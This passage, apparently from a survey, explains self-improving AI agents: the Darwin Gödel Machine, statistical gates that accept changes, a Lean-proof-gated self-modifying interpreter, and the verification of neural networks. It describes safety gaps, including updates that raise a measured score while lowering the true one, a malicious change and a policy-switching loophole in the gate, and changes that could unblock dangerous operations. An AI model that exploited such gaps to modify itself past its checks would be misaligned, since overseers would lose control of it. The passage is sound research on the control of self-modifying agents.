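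Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but dropped its requirement for proofs. They argue that it's impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and how the underlying language model was trained. A theorem prover could show that the tool works as specified without showing that it helps the agent.

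Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a small program around it, and keeps an archive of every working version. Each round goes like this:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few children.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark runs and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add the feature to its own code.
4. Test the child on a few coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
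5. Keep the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rewriting) never changed. All the gains came from the code around it, such as better editing tools and making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. A run took about two weeks.

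Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A rule that required every version to score higher than its parent would have rejected both, and their descendants, including the best agent, would never have been built. In principle, an expected-utility proof could count a version's value as a stepping stone, but nobody knows how to calculate that value in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates it from experience by taking a version's descendants into account when judging it.

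### What testing can guarantee

A good test score may not mean a better agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent less and less safe. They ran everything in a sandbox and didn't let the agents modify the process that selected them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a theoretical chain of updates in which every update raises the score the gate can measure but lowers the true score.

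Even when the benchmark measures the right thing, the gate can err by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* simulated runs of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program, where the true effect of every change was known. With the looser error tolerance reported, a gate that used eight test problems per change accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of runs.

The remedy is to divide a fixed error budget among all the tests the agent will ever make. With a total budget of 5%, one rule allows the *k*-th test an error probability of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). The first test gets 2.5% and the second about 0.8%, and the total error probability never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are.

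Small improvements then need a lot of evidence. For the simplest test in the paper, a sufficient number of comparisons between the old and new versions is

*n* = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the error probability allowed for this test, and β is the chance of missing the improvement. The first test needs about 59,000 comparisons to have a 90% chance of accepting a real gain of two percentage points, and the tenth needs about 92,000. For a gain of ten points, the first test needs only about 2,400. More efficient tests may need fewer comparisons. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks, which is enough to find large gains but not to certify small ones.

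### An interpreter that changes itself only on proof

Requiring a proof before a program modifies itself works when what must be proved is modest enough. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a language in which programs can change the interpreter that runs them. A change goes through only if it comes with a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that it preserves the old behaviour. Either a person or a language model can propose the change.

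The language puts the operation first, so `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2 and gives 3. One rule in the interpreter decides what to do with every such expression. Originally, an expression that starts with a number, such as `(2 3 4)`, has no result. The first proposed change gives it one:

```
to apply f to some arguments:
    if f is a number, multiply it by all the arguments
    otherwise, do what the old rule did
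```

Now `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The proof that the change preserves old behaviour has two cases. If *f* is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. If *f* is anything else, the new rule applies the old one and returns its result. Lean accepts the proof, and the gate admits the change.

The second proposal runs the current rule and doubles any number that comes out. `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6 instead of 3. That one example shows that the change doesn't preserve old behaviour, so no valid proof exists and the gate refuses it. Amin publishes code under the name namin, and the tests in namin's *lean-emerald* show what happens with and without the gate:

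| Expression | Original | After the first change | After both changes, with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| `(2 3 4)` | no result | 24 | 48 |

*lean-emerald* also contains a proof about the gate itself. Any program without side effects that worked in the original interpreter still gives the same result after any changes the gate admits. The proof covers changes nobody has thought of yet, and an agent would want this kind of guarantee about its successors. This is possible because Lean is outside the interpreter. Programs can change the interpreter, and in the full design they can even change a gate's policy by passing a gate one level up, but they can't change Lean's kernel. People supply the trust in Lean's logic, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof. The whole development is about 3,600 lines, compared with 19,000 for an earlier version.

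A companion program called *climber* strengthens a small logic under the same kind of control. It admits new axioms that come with a Lean proof of their truth. One such axiom says that whatever the original logic proves is true. The extended logic can then prove the original one consistent, which the original provably can't do. Fallenstein and Soares's agent had to move down a sequence of ever weaker theories. This extension is one step in the opposite direction, and again the justification comes from Lean, a stronger system.

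In Amin's *lean-green*, an earlier version, Claude proposes the changes. In one demonstration, the gate blocks a malicious change that would otherwise make the interpreter return a constant, giving 0 for `(+ 1 2)`. Amin also had to close a loophole that let a proposal switch to a laxer policy while the interpreter was still evaluating it. Lean still runs code in Claude's proposal before the gate checks it, a danger that a sandbox like Comparator's would contain.

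Preserving old behaviour is a much weaker requirement than a target theorem. If the old interpreter computes a wrong result, the gate rejects the fix because it changes that result. The requirement also protects only expressions that used to give a result. If an interpreter blocked a dangerous operation by giving no result, a change that made the operation succeed could pass. The designers of an agent would have to list the operations that must keep failing.

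### Proofs about neural networks

An agent's successor would probably contain a trained neural network, which is much harder to reason about than an interpreter because nobody designed its millions or billions of weights to be easy to prove things about.

The usual approach is to follow a range of inputs through the network and calculate the range of possible outputs. This is fast, but the calculated range is often wider than the true one. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two units in the network both compute *x*, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 0. A method that tracks only each unit's range doesn't record that the two units are equal, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. Such errors can grow from layer to layer until the range is too wide to be useful.

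Exact methods avoid this by splitting into cases. In many networks, each unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that rules out most combinations without examining them. They used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, built for a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

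Larger networks have usually come with weaker guarantees. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter tested an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They ran it on many copies of each picture, each with random noise added, and took a vote among its answers. For 49% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection, they could certify that the vote was correct and would stay correct under any change to the picture up to a set size, equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The certificate is statistical, so it has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers only the vote, not any single answer from the network.

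Understanding how a network works can shorten proofs about it. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers they had trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained copies. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for larger networks. Shorter proofs relied on knowledge of the network's internal mechanism, and they tended to certify a lower accuracy than the network really had.

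DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion weights. Even if methods for verifying neural networks scaled to that size, somebody would still have to state what to prove. "Changing one pixel doesn't change the network's answer" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "this network gives good advice".

The safest proof about a successor may therefore be one that doesn't mention its network. In *svenvs*, the theorem covers every possible program behind the gate, so it holds whatever the network inside has learned. This keeps the successor within its rules but can't show that the new network is better than the old one, so the agent would have to fall back on testing for that. *Statistical Gödel Machines* includes a small example with an image classifier, in which the gate certified one new set of weights as an improvement, then rejected a further candidate trained from those weights.
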